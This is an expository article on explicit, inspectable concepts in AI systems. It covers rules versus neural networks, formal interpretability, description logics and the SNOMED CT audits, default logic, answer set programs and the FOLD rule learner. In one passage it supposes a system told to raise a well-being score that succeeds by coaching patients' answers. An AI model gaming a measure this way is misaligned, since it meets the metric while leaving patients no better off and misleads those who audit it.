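# Explicit, inspectable concepts in AI systems and their use in auditing what neural networks learn

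## What a concept is and what makes its structure explicit

In artificial intelligence, a concept is whatever a system uses to sort things into a kind and draw conclusions about that kind. Some systems store their concepts as written rules that a person can read. Neural networks, the technology behind current image classifiers and chatbots, store theirs as patterns of numbers acquired in training, which a person cannot interpret just by reading them. Rules dominated early AI research, but the most capable systems now use neural networks. Written concepts, either inside such a system or alongside it, might help people find out what it has learned. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as an explicit concept, and people use the word "explicit" loosely.

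### One concept held in two ways

Take the concept "bird". A programmer could write it like this:

```
IF x has feathers AND x has a beak THEN x is a bird
IF x is a bird THEN x hatched from an egg
IF x is a bird THEN x can fly
```

The system uses the top line to classify things as birds or non-birds, and the lines below it to infer more about the birds. The line about flying is false of penguins, but is included deliberately. Given a record that an animal has feathers and a beak, the system matches the record against the top line, adds "is a bird", and then adds the conclusions about eggs and flying.

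An image classifier represents "bird" differently. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units, and the number a unit computes for a given photograph is its activation. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. With incoming numbers 0.5, 2 and 1, weights 1, −0.5 and 2, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 0.5 − 1 + 2 − 0.5, so the activation is 1. The final layer computes a score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

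Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a photograph that people have labelled, measures how far the scores fall from the correct label, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many photographs. Nobody sets the weights by hand or has to write down anything about feathers. If training goes well, the network ends up with a learned concept, a distinction between birds and everything else that is stored in its weights and reflected in its activations.

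Sometimes a single hidden unit has a high activation for birds and a low one for other things. More often the distinction is spread over many units. A layer of 512 hidden units gives 512 activations for each photograph, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional "activation space". If photographs of birds lie further along some direction in that space than other photographs do, a photograph's position along that direction works as a score for "bird". For example, suppose a layer has only two units and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). If a robin produces activations (3, 1) and a car produces (0.5, 1), the robin scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 and the car scores 1, so a cutoff of 2 separates them. Networks can also fit more such directions into a layer than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

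### Sorting, inferring and covering

Besides being harder to read than the rules, the classifier can only sort. It may label every robin correctly, but it cannot be used to find out whether a robin hatched from an egg, because it has no output for that. When AI researchers write that a network has learned the concept "bird", they often mean only that it can sort birds from other things, whereas psychologists often mean more. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers use "concept" both for a mental representation that refers to things in the world and for the body of information that people use to categorise those things and reason about them. The written rules above contain a little of that information, unlike the classifier's label.

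Logicians distinguish a concept's extent, the things it covers, from its intent, the conditions it sets. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) gives the example of "human", whose extent includes Socrates and Caesar and whose intent includes being bipedal and rational. Concepts with different intents can have the same extent. For example, "living animal with feathers" and "living descendant of the theropod dinosaurs" pick out the same creatures by different conditions. An observer can sample the extent of a neural network's concept by feeding in photographs and noting the labels, but there is no written intent to look up. Two classifiers may rely on different features yet agree on every photograph in a test set, so testing on those photographs cannot tell them apart.

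The definition account, or "classical theory", holds that people store a set of conditions under a word like "bird", each necessary and together sufficient, as "unmarried" and "man" are for "bachelor". Philosophers have found almost no uncontroversial definitions of this kind, and the account does not explain why people classify apples as fruit faster than they classify plums, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* entry points out. The prototype account, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed, explains this by proposing that people store the properties birds typically have and count something as a bird if it has enough of them, so a penguin counts as an atypical bird. (On the related exemplar account, people store a few remembered birds and compare new cases with them.) But similarity does not explain every judgment. Most people, including children, say that a dog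 surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. The theory account explains this answer by a rudimentary biology in which hidden properties make a dog a dog, but it implies that two people with different beliefs about dogs may not share a concept at all. Researchers now largely accept that people use all of these structures, on different occasions.

Otsuka connects the definition account of concepts with the hierarchies of terms in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and the similarity accounts with the vector spaces in which neural networks place words and images. An expert system's rule for "bird" and a neural network's direction for "bird" therefore resemble rival accounts of the human concept, and we have no reason to expect either to reproduce every way people use the word.

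### Three conditions for "explicit"

The structure of a concept is explicit in a system when three things hold:

1. A written statement exists of the conditions under which the concept applies and of what follows from it.
2. The system computes its conclusions from that statement.
3. Changing the statement changes the conclusions.

The condition about change provides a way to test the condition about computation. It is often hard to see what a program computes from, but one can easily edit a line, run the program again and see what changes.

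This definition is close to a formulation by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, quoted on a University at Buffalo page, *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. Smith described structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what a system knows, and that also "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing its behaviour. He hypothesised that every mechanical intelligence must contain such structures. The definition above uses his description but not his claim that such structures are necessary, which neural networks put in doubt.

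Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, describes a prevailing everyday distinction in which explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words. That sense is too weak for auditing machines, because a description of a system's behaviour may be accurate even if its content isn't represented in the system. The standard example is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's chess computer. It may make good sense to describe the machine as thinking that it should get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content.

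Four cases show where the definition draws the line.

A decision tree has an explicit structure. It is a branching series of questions (does it have feathers? If yes, does it have a beak? If yes, it is a bird). The system reaches its answer by following the branches, and replacing a question changes the answers.

A lookup table is less clear-cut. Suppose it lists ten thousand species by name, each marked "bird" or "not bird". The table exists in writing, the system reads its answers from it, and editing an entry changes an answer. But it records the extent without the intent, so editing the entry for "robin" affects only robins, and the table gives no answer for a species it doesn't list. It is an explicit list of members but a very poor explicit concept. By contrast, a table indexed by features, with one row for each combination of feathers and beak, has four rows and the same content as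 the top line of the rules.

A comment in source code does not make a concept's structure explicit in the system, because programmers write comments for each other and the computer ignores them. Changing a comment from "a bird has feathers" to "a bird has fur" does not change any of the program's outputs.

A language model can write a good definition of "bird" when asked, but the evidence so far gives reason to doubt that it sorts animals by that definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and marked 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models misjudged whether an example fitted the concept in more than a quarter of cases (random guessing would be wrong half the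 time), and they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the verse did not rhyme.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But better scores would not show that a model uses the definition it states. It could apply "bird" without error from its weights and generate the definition separately, so that the definition has no effect on its answers. If the model writes the definition first and then reasons from it, the definition may affect the answers. Altering the definition and checking whether the answers change would test this.

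### Inspectable, understandable, correct, auditable

A structure is inspectable when a person can read it without a further tool that guesses at its meaning. The rules for "bird" meet this definition, though that is a modest achievement. The classifier's activations do not, because anyone can print the 512 numbers, but connecting them with birds requires a method for finding directions in activation space, and that method can be mistaken.

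People cannot understand everything they can read. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and". Its syntax and meaning can be well defined, but no person can do anything useful with it.

A readable rule can still be wrong. "IF x is a bird THEN x can fly" is easy to read, so a person who knows about penguins can spot the error before the system applies the rule to one.

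Auditing is also distinct from inspection, and either can be possible without the other. An audit is an organised test of stated claims about what a system has learned or will do. An auditor can test the claim "this classifier labels at least 95 of every 100 penguin photographs as birds" by collecting penguin photographs and counting how many it labels as birds, without examining the classifier's internals. Anyone can read the rule "IF x has the nature of a bird THEN x is a bird", but an auditor cannot test it because nobody has specified what counts as having that nature.

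That last example raises the problem of grounding, the link between a symbol and the things in the world it is meant to stand for. A program that runs the bird rules responds only to the shape of the symbol "feathers", so it would reach the same conclusions if the symbol were replaced everywhere with "G17". When a zoologist types in the records, the zoologist supplies the grounding. When the system takes in photographs instead, some component, now usually a neural network, has to identify which of them show feathers, and it can get this wrong even if every rule is readable and true. Writing more rules does not obviously fix this. Philosophers found a version of the problem in human concepts. A person who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles is wrong about arthritis but is still thinking about arthritis. The information stored with a concept therefore does not, in any straightforward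 way, determine what the concept refers to.

### A formal definition of interpretability

"Interpretable" is the word most researchers use where this discussion has used several, and they have mostly defined it informally, for instance as a user's ability to predict what a method will output. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into an equation. Let *m* be the function that the system computes, *h* the user's own way of reaching an answer, and τ a translation from the system's variables into the user's terms. The system is interpretable for that user if

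$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Inference equivariance, as the paper defines it, means that running the system and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and working out the answer oneself. The paper's example is a function with two inputs and one output, where (0, 1) gives 1, (0, 0) gives 1 and (1, 0) gives 0. For pictures of the digits zero and one, the inputs stand for "is a one" and "is red", and the output stands for "is even". For (0, 0), the system outputs 1, which translates to "even". A user who starts from "not a one, not red" concludes that the digit is a zero and therefore even. The two results agree, as they do for the other two input pairs. A bad translation, such as one that turns both values of the first input into "is a one", breaks the agreement.

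Several things follow. Interpretability is relative to a user, since *h* belongs to somebody. It comes in degrees, because the equation may hold for some inputs and fail for others. And checking it naively is hopeless: an image of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible values, about 10^30. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong, since the usual estimate is around 10^80 and it would take a 17 by 17 image to pass it. Nobody is going to check 10^30 cases either, so the point survives.)

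Barbiero and colleagues use concepts to reduce how much a user must check. If a model's answer depends on the image only through a few yes-or-no concepts, the user need only check the combinations of those concepts, such as the four combinations of "feathers" and "beak". The paper defines a concept as a set of sentences and a set of objects that determine each other. The objects are exactly those of which all the sentences are true, and the sentences are exactly those true of all the objects. The sentences are the concept's intent, and the objects are its extent. A translation is sound if it preserves this relation between sentences and objects, as translating "red" to the Latin "rubrum" does and translating it to "unum" (one) does not.

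To rely on this saving, someone has to show that the answer depends on nothing else in the image and that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The equation alone does not guarantee the second condition. In an example from the same paper, a system has swapped its symbols for zero and one, and a translation swaps them back. Grounding has failed, because each symbol stands for the opposite of its name, yet every answer about parity is correct.

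The definition adds a user and a testable criterion to the three conditions for "explicit". A system can meet the definition without being explicit, since a sealed box satisfies the equation if its user can predict every answer, even if nothing is written down. In a follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) concede that prediction is essential but not enough. They add three requirements: the system should discard information irrelevant to the task, its variables should mean what the user's words mean, and its structure should be of a type the user can reason about. A decision tree over individual pixels is written, used and editable, and therefore explicit, but it is uninterpretable by that standard.

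*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that this programme leaves unclear how a violated requirement leads to a concrete failure in existing methods. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look for structure that fits human concepts may miss other structure that affects what the system does. The second objection seems more serious for auditing neural networks, because training selects weights for low error, even if those weights rely on distinctions people have no words for.

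## Definitions by necessary and sufficient conditions

The strictest way to write down a concept is to list conditions that every member must meet and that together guarantee membership, as in the definition of "bachelor". The rule that identified birds by feathers and a beak was looser because it gave only a sufficient condition. A system cannot use that rule to conclude that something without feathers is not a bird.

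According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strict definitions are attractive because the same conditions explain how people learn a concept (they assemble it from simpler ones), how they sort things (they check each condition) and what the word refers to (whatever meets the conditions). Strict definitions also appeal to programmers because a computer can calculate with them.

### A worked example

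Description logics are a family of formal languages for writing such definitions. They underlie the main web standard for ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that state how the concepts of some field relate to each other. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, introduce them through family relations, and this small set adapts their example:

```
Parent           ≡  ∃parentOf.⊤
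Mother           ≡  Female ⊓ Parent
DaughtersMother  ≡  Female ⊓ ∃parentOf.Female
Male ⊓ Female    ⊑  ⊥
```

The capitalised words stand for concepts, each covering a set of individuals, and "parentOf" stands for a relation between two individuals. The symbols read as follows (two of them come up only later):

| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| A ≡ B | A and B cover exactly the same individuals |
| A ⊑ B | every A is a B |
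| A ⊓ B | both A and B |
| A ⊔ B | A or B, or both |
| ∃parentOf.A | parent of at least one A |
| ∀parentOf.A | parent of nothing except As |
| ⊤ | anything at all |
| ⊥ | nothing |

A parent is anything that is the parent of at least one thing, a mother is a female parent, and a daughter's mother is a female who is the parent of at least one female. The last line means that nothing in this vocabulary is both male and female.

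None of these lines states that a daughter's mother is a mother. A reasoner, which is a program that computes what follows from a set of definitions, can derive it:

1. Take any individual *x* that falls under DaughtersMother. By the definition, *x* is female and is the parent of some female *y*.
2. Everything falls under ⊤, including *y*, so *x* is the parent of at least one thing.
3. Being the parent of at least one thing is sufficient for Parent, so *x* is a parent.
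4. Being female and a parent is sufficient for Mother, so *x* is a mother.

Since *x* could be any instance of DaughtersMother, DaughtersMother ⊑ Mother. The derivation needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. If the top line had ⊑ in place of ≡, it would mean only that every parent has a child, and the derivation could not continue past step 2.

### What a reader can check

Anyone who has learned the symbols can check each definition against what they know about mothers and go through the derivation line by line. A machine can also search for contradictions. Suppose an editor means to write "Father ≡ Male ⊓ Parent" but types "Father ≡ Male ⊓ Mother". Every father is then male and, being a mother, also female. Nothing is both, so there can be no fathers. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) calls such a concept unsatisfiable and an ontology that contains one incoherent.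 The other definitions still work until someone records that John is a father. No possible situation then fits all the statements, so every statement follows from them, including that Julia is her own mother.

These definitions are easy to misread. The expression ∀parentOf.Female covers people whose children are all girls, but also people with no children, which Krötzsch and colleagues say is often forgotten. They also warn against mistaking definitions for checks on data. If an ontology states that every son is male and a clerk enters Joan as a son by mistake, a reasoner infers that Joan is male, whereas a database with a matching constraint would report an error because it has no record that Joan is male.

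### Amputated fingers

Health care providers in over fifty countries use SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, to code patient records, according to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*. Its editors write definitions in a simple description logic, and a reasoner uses them to place each concept in the hierarchy. *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) examined the January 2005 release, which had 379,691 concept names and more than five million derivable "every A is a B" relationships. One was that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand.

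They explain the error with a simplified version of the definitions (the names here are spelled out):

```
AmputationOfFinger  ≡  Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerStructure
AmputationOfHand    ≡  Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandStructure
FingerStructure     ⊑  HandPart
HandPart            ⊑  HandStructure ⊓ ∃part.WholeHand
```

"HandStructure" covers the hand and all its parts, and "HandPart" covers only the parts. By the third line, a finger structure is a hand part, and by the fourth, a hand part is a hand structure. It follows logically that an amputation at a finger structure is an amputation at a hand structure, which is the definition of an amputation of the hand.

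The logic behind SNOMED CT could not express that a part of a part is a part of the whole, so its editors used "every A is a B" links to get the same effect. These links make an injury to the finger an injury to the hand, which clinicians want, but they also make an amputation of the finger an amputation of the hand, which is wrong. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues trace the error to a link that should have pointed to the entire finger instead of the finger structure. They propose a richer logic with two relations. "Has-location" carries over from part to whole and is used for injuries, while "has-exact-location" does not carry over and is used for amputations.

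The responsible statements are hard to find by eye among 379,704, so Baader and Suntisrivaraporn automated the search for a minimal set that still gives the unwanted conclusion. Repeatedly halving the set of statements took 26 minutes, while deleting them one at a time had not finished after 24 hours. Halving took only half a second when they first cut the terminology down to the 57 statements that could bear on finger amputation. It found six statements, which form the only minimal set that gives the conclusion. Over a large sample of other relationships, 78% of the minimal sets had ten statements or fewer, few enough for a person to read. The search is also exact, so people can use it to inspect a large structure without guessing what anything means.

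But a search like this begins after somebody has noticed an absurd conclusion. Looking for contradictions would not have helped, because this logic has no "not" and no ⊥, so no set of definitions in it can contradict itself. All the definitions come out true in a world with one object that falls under every concept and stands in every relation to itself. Some errors also produce no absurd conclusion. In *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, Wei and Bodenreider (2010) describe two that human reviewers found and the reasoner did not: a missing "is a" link and a concept that appeared twice.

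The finger was not an isolated case. Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, checked a core subset of SNOMED CT for two practical projects and found major problems with concepts central to medicine. The hierarchy classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen, and did not classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease. Most of the errors were systematic. The auditors confirmed each suspected cause by changing it, rerunning the reasoner and checking that only the intended conclusions changed. The work took under three person-months, and in many cases they could find the cause only with the reasoner's help. They judged the hierarchies too unreliable for their own applications but advised against abandoning the logic, because correcting a mistake also corrects the wrong conclusions the reasoner drew from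 it.

### The case against definitions

The editors of SNOMED CT knew what a finger amputation was and wrote it down wrongly. Philosophers and psychologists have raised a deeper objection, which is that for many ordinary concepts there is no right definition to write. Put together from its usual sources, the argument runs:

1. A definition is right only if every member of the concept meets its conditions and nothing else does.
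2. The things that an ordinary word covers need not share any features that meet this standard.
3. People who use the word competently sort things by resemblance to typical cases, without checking a list of conditions.
4. Conditions that fit every known case can still leave new cases undecided.
5. So a system that holds ordinary concepts as definitions will sort some things differently from the people whose concepts they are.

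In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games need not all share a feature. He asked readers to look at board games, card games and ball games and see whether anything is common to all of them. The card game patience has no competition between players, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not winning or losing. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities between games, which he compared to the resemblances among members of a family.

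This shows that people manage perfectly well with a word that they cannot define, and that the obvious definitions of "game" fail. It doesn't show that every definition fails. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), proposed that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and philosophers still argue about whether he was right. There is also a formal difficulty. If membership means having at least two of the features A, B and C, then

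(A ⊓ B) ⊔ (A ⊓ C) ⊔ (B ⊓ C)

is a necessary and sufficient condition, even though the members share no single feature. Wittgenstein dismissed this sort of move as playing with words, and for a human reader he had a point: "at least six of these ten features" takes 210 combinations to write out in this way. A computer has no trouble with 210 combinations. What the formula does require is a fixed list of features, and for "game" nobody has one.

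Eleanor Rosch's experiments support the claim about how people sort, since people were slower and less accurate with atypical members of a category. The definition account does not explain such results, but it is consistent with them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rated 4 a better example of an even number than 106, although they also agreed that a number is either even or not. "Even number" has an exact definition, so graded ratings cannot show that a concept lacks one.

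Prototypes are also harder to combine than definitions. Joining the definitions of "female" and "parent" with ⊓ gives the definition of "female parent", but the prototype of a pet fish can't be derived so simply from those of a pet and a fish. The typical pet fish is brightly coloured, though neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if concepts exist independently of anyone's mind, experiments on how people categorise reveal much less about the concepts themselves than about how people grasp them. For an AI system, whether it puts the same things in the same category as the people it works for matters far more than how quickly people make those judgments.

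The claim about new cases comes from law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of cases in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. He later called this "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

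A legislature can define "vehicle" as anything with wheels and a motor. A ban on vehicles then allows bicycles and covers delivery robots, which nobody had in mind in 1958, but it also covers motorised wheelchairs. Hart's example therefore shows that whoever writes a definition decides cases before having thought about them, and may decide them badly. It does not show that definitions leave cases open, since a sufficiently blunt one settles nearly all of them. How much deciding in advance matters depends on how many cases fall outside the core, and Hart's argument includes no estimate of that number.

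Later writers added an ambulance to the example, which raises a separate problem. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so refining the definition of "vehicle" will not help. The rule needs an exception, but a description logic does not allow exceptions, because adding a statement never withdraws a conclusion. If an editor adds "ambulances may enter" to "no vehicle may enter", the result is a contradiction as soon as there is an ambulance. The usual solution is to use default rules, which more specific information can override.

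### Describing usage or fixing it

Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, applied the objection to machines in *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI* (2015). An autonomous system may have to act on concepts such as well-being and rights, which he claimed cannot be formally defined by an explicit set of necessary and sufficient criteria. He suggested building systems that form their concepts roughly as the human brain does.

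A long record of failed definitions supports this as a forecast. Since Edmund Gettier's challenge in 1963, philosophers have widely agreed that "justified true belief" is not a complete definition of knowledge, and dozens of papers have produced no accepted replacement. "Well-being" is probably no easier to define. But past failures don't prove that success is impossible, so "cannot" is too strong.

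One can accept nearly all of Sotala's argument and still defend definitions, because a definition need not describe how people already use a word. A community can stipulate one when agreement among its members matters more than matching existing usage. Wittgenstein himself allowed for this. People could measure in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres, but the definition helps two builders who have agreed on a fence of 40 paces. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet of the solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Many people went on calling it a planet, but astronomers had a shared category. SNOMED CT has a similar purpose, because hospitals that exchange records need each code to cover the same cases everywhere, even if a particular doctor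 would have classified some cases differently.

Sotala's own examples can be partly defined by stipulation. Electoral law grants the right to vote by age and citizenship. On the World Health Organization's five-item well-being index, people rate each statement from 0 to 5, and clinicians commonly read a total below 13 as a sign of poor well-being. An auditor can test whether a system flags every patient who scores below 13. But a system whose goal is to raise the score could succeed by coaching patients on their answers, which would satisfy the agreed definition without improving their well-being.

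## Rules that allow exceptions

Description logics cannot make an exception for ambulances because they are monotonic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define the property as follows, where Γ and Δ are sets of sentences, φ is a conclusion and ▷ means "supports":

$$\text{If } \Gamma \triangleright \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \triangleright \varphi.$$

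In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when we add more statements. Everyday inference often lacks this property. Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they drop that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Inference is non-monotonic when a new statement can remove an old conclusion. A rule is defeasible when its conclusion holds unless further information blocks it.

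### Default logic

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed the best-known formal treatment, default logic, in 1980. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, describe its central device, the default rule, which has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion:

$$\frac{\text{prerequisite} : \text{justification}}{\text{conclusion}}$$

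If the prerequisite holds and the justification is consistent with what the system already believes, the system adds the conclusion. For birds, the rule is

$$\frac{bird(x) : flies(x)}{flies(x)}$$

Here "*x* flies" is both the justification and the conclusion. If *x* is a bird and nothing rules out that *x* flies, the system concludes that *x* flies. It does not need evidence that the justification is true.

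Suppose the system's only fact is that Tweety is a bird. The prerequisite holds and nothing contradicts "Tweety flies", so the system adds it. Then somebody adds that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. "Tweety does not fly" now follows by ordinary logic. When the system recomputes its conclusions, the justification contradicts this, so the default does not apply and the system no longer concludes that Tweety flies.

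This works because "no penguin flies" is a strict rule. If "penguins do not fly" is itself a default, each default can block the other, and the result depends on which one the system applies first. In the standard example, the Nixon diamond, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. If the system applies the Quaker default first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which contradicts the justification of the Republican default. If it applies the Republican default first, it concludes the opposite.

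Reiter used the term "extension" for a set of conclusions reached by applying defaults until no more apply. The Nixon diamond has two incompatible extensions, and default logic gives no basis for choosing between them. A cautious system accepts only the conclusions found in every extension, while a bold one picks a single extension and accepts everything in it.

### Settling a conflict with a priority

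In the case of the penguin, people do have a preference, because the rule about penguins is more specific than the rule about birds. A defeasible theory lets an author write such preferences down. Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define it as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R a set of rules and > a superiority relation between rules. The penguin case looks like this:

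```
Fact:   penguin(tweety)
r1:     penguin(x) → bird(x)
r2:     bird(x)    ⇒ flies(x)
r3:     penguin(x) ⇒ ¬flies(x)
r3 > r2
```

The arrow → marks a strict rule, ⇒ marks a defeasible one, and ¬ means "not". A third kind of rule, the defeater, can block a conclusion but never establish one. "If a bird has an injured wing, it might not fly" is a defeater because an injured wing is a reason to stop assuming that the bird flies, but it doesn't prove that the bird can't.

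A system may draw a conclusion *q* defeasibly if *q* follows from the facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it needs all of the following:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule for *q* has conditions that all hold.
2. The opposite of *q* does not follow from the facts and strict rules.
3. Every rule for the opposite of *q* either has a condition that the system has shown to be unprovable or loses to a superior rule for *q* whose conditions hold.

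In the Tweety example, *q* is "Tweety does not fly." Rule r3 supports *q* because Tweety is a penguin, and no strict rule makes Tweety fly. The only opposing rule is r2. Its condition holds because r1 makes Tweety a bird, but r3 is superior to r2. The system therefore concludes that Tweety does not fly.

In the Nixon diamond without a priority, the third requirement fails both for "pacifist" and for "not a pacifist", so the system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. If an author ranks the rule about Republicans above the rule about Quakers, the system concludes that he was not. Similarly, the ambulance may enter the park because the rule "ambulances may enter" ranks above "vehicles may not enter".

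When two rules conflict, a program can sometimes work out which one takes priority. It can prefer the rule about penguins to the rule about birds because penguins are a kind of bird. Neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other, so somebody has to decide which of those rules takes priority. According to Olson and colleagues, software that handles rules from several authorities commonly prefers the most specific rule, the most recent one or the one from the highest authority. These preferences can clash. If the exemption for ambulances dates from 2010 and the ban on all vehicles from 2020, the more specific rule allows the ambulance but the more recent one bans it.

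Default logic and defeasible theories can also produce different conclusions from the same rules. Suppose that pacifists are typically politically active and that people who reject pacifism are too. In default logic, both extensions contain "Nixon is politically active", so even a cautious system accepts it. In a defeasible theory without priorities, the system establishes neither that Nixon was a pacifist nor that he was not, so it can't apply either rule about political activity and doesn't draw the conclusion. Kirkpatrick and Sterken list a similar inference about doves and hawks among the standard patterns of default reasoning, but leave it out of the patterns they treat as uncontroversial. Somebody who inspects a set of defaults therefore has to know both the rules and which logic the system uses.

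### Answer set programs

In practice, programmers often write defaults as answer set programs, in which the bird rule becomes

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "ab" is short for "abnormal". The word "not" is weaker than the ¬ of ordinary logic, because "not ab(X)" holds when the program cannot derive that X is abnormal, whereas "¬ab(X)" would require a proof that X is normal.

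An answer set is a set of conclusions that the program reproduces when it is read against that set. To test a candidate set, delete every rule that has "not q" in it for some q in the set, delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and work out what follows. If the result is the candidate set, it is an answer set. In *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs*, Shakerin and Gupta (2018) give a two-line program that has more than one:

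```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

For the candidate {p}, the test removes the second rule and reduces the first to "p" without conditions. The result is {p}, which matches the candidate, so {p} passes. {q} passes in the same way. The empty set fails because both rules remain and give {p, q}, and {p, q} fails because both rules are removed and nothing can be derived. The program therefore has two answer sets, much as the Nixon diamond has two extensions.

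### Learning a default and then its exceptions

People can write such rules by hand, but a program can also learn them from examples. FOLD (First Order Learner of Default rules), an algorithm by Farhad Shakerin and Gopal Gupta, first learns what is normally true and then learns the exceptions. Its published example starts from this background knowledge:

```
bird(X) :- penguin(X).
bird(tweety).   bird(et).
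cat(kitty).     penguin(polly).
```

FOLD has to find rules for "fly" that cover the positive examples, tweety and et, and exclude the negative examples, polly and kitty.

It begins with the rule "everything flies", which covers all four animals, and adds conditions to remove the negative examples. To compare conditions it uses a score called information gain:

$$IG = t \times (\log_2 s_1 - \log_2 s_0)$$

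*s*₀ and *s*₁ are the shares of positive examples among those the rule covers before and after the change, and *t* is the number of positive examples the rule still covers afterwards. The condition "bird" keeps tweety and et and removes kitty, but it also keeps polly, which is a penguin and therefore a bird. Its gain is 2 × (log₂ ⅔ − log₂ ½), or about 0.83. "Cat" and "penguin" keep no positive examples and have zero gain, so FOLD chooses "bird".

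The rule "birds fly" still covers polly, and no further positive condition improves it. FOLD now swaps the examples, so that polly becomes the positive example, and calls itself to find a rule for the cases that went wrong. It finds "penguin", invents a name for the exception and attaches the exception to the default. (The printed trace drops tweety and et before the swap, which looks like a slip, since with no counterexamples left the formula gives "penguin" no gain. If they stay in as negative examples, the gain is about 1.6.)

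The resulting program has two lines:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The first line is a rule that X flies if X is a bird and the program cannot derive that X is abnormal in the sense "ab0". The second line makes every penguin abnormal in that sense. Tweety is a bird, and the program cannot derive that it is a penguin, so it flies. Polly is a penguin and therefore a bird, but it is abnormal in the sense "ab0", so the first rule does not apply. Kitty does not fly, because no rule implies that it does and the program treats what it cannot derive as false.

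Shakerin and Gupta contrast this with FOIL, the older algorithm that they extended, which learns

```
fly(X) :- not cat(X), not penguin(X).
```

This rule classifies all four animals correctly, but it also implies that a teapot flies. By the formula above, "bird", "not cat" and "not penguin" all score 0.83 at the first step, so FOIL could have reached "bird, not penguin" if it had broken the tie differently. FOLD excludes the bad rule by design, because it considers only positive conditions until it turns to exceptions.

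FOLD also separates exceptions from noise. When Shakerin and Gupta added "jet" to the things that fly, with no other information about it, FOLD kept the two lines and added one that lists jet by name. Because that line covers one object and states no condition, a reader can see that the program has learned nothing general about jets.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In another of their examples, planes fly unless they are damaged, birds fly unless they are penguins, and "super penguins" fly after all. FOLD handles planes with a default and an exception for damage, and it learns three lines for the birds:

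```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- penguin(X).
fly(X) :- superpenguin(X).
```

FOLD picks the condition that looks best at each step. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) points out that such a search can get stuck and produce more rules than the data require. FOLD also learns only programs in which no rules depend on each other through "not", a restriction that the 2018 paper removes in an extended version. A later system, NeSyFOLD, applies this kind of learning to the hidden units of neural networks.

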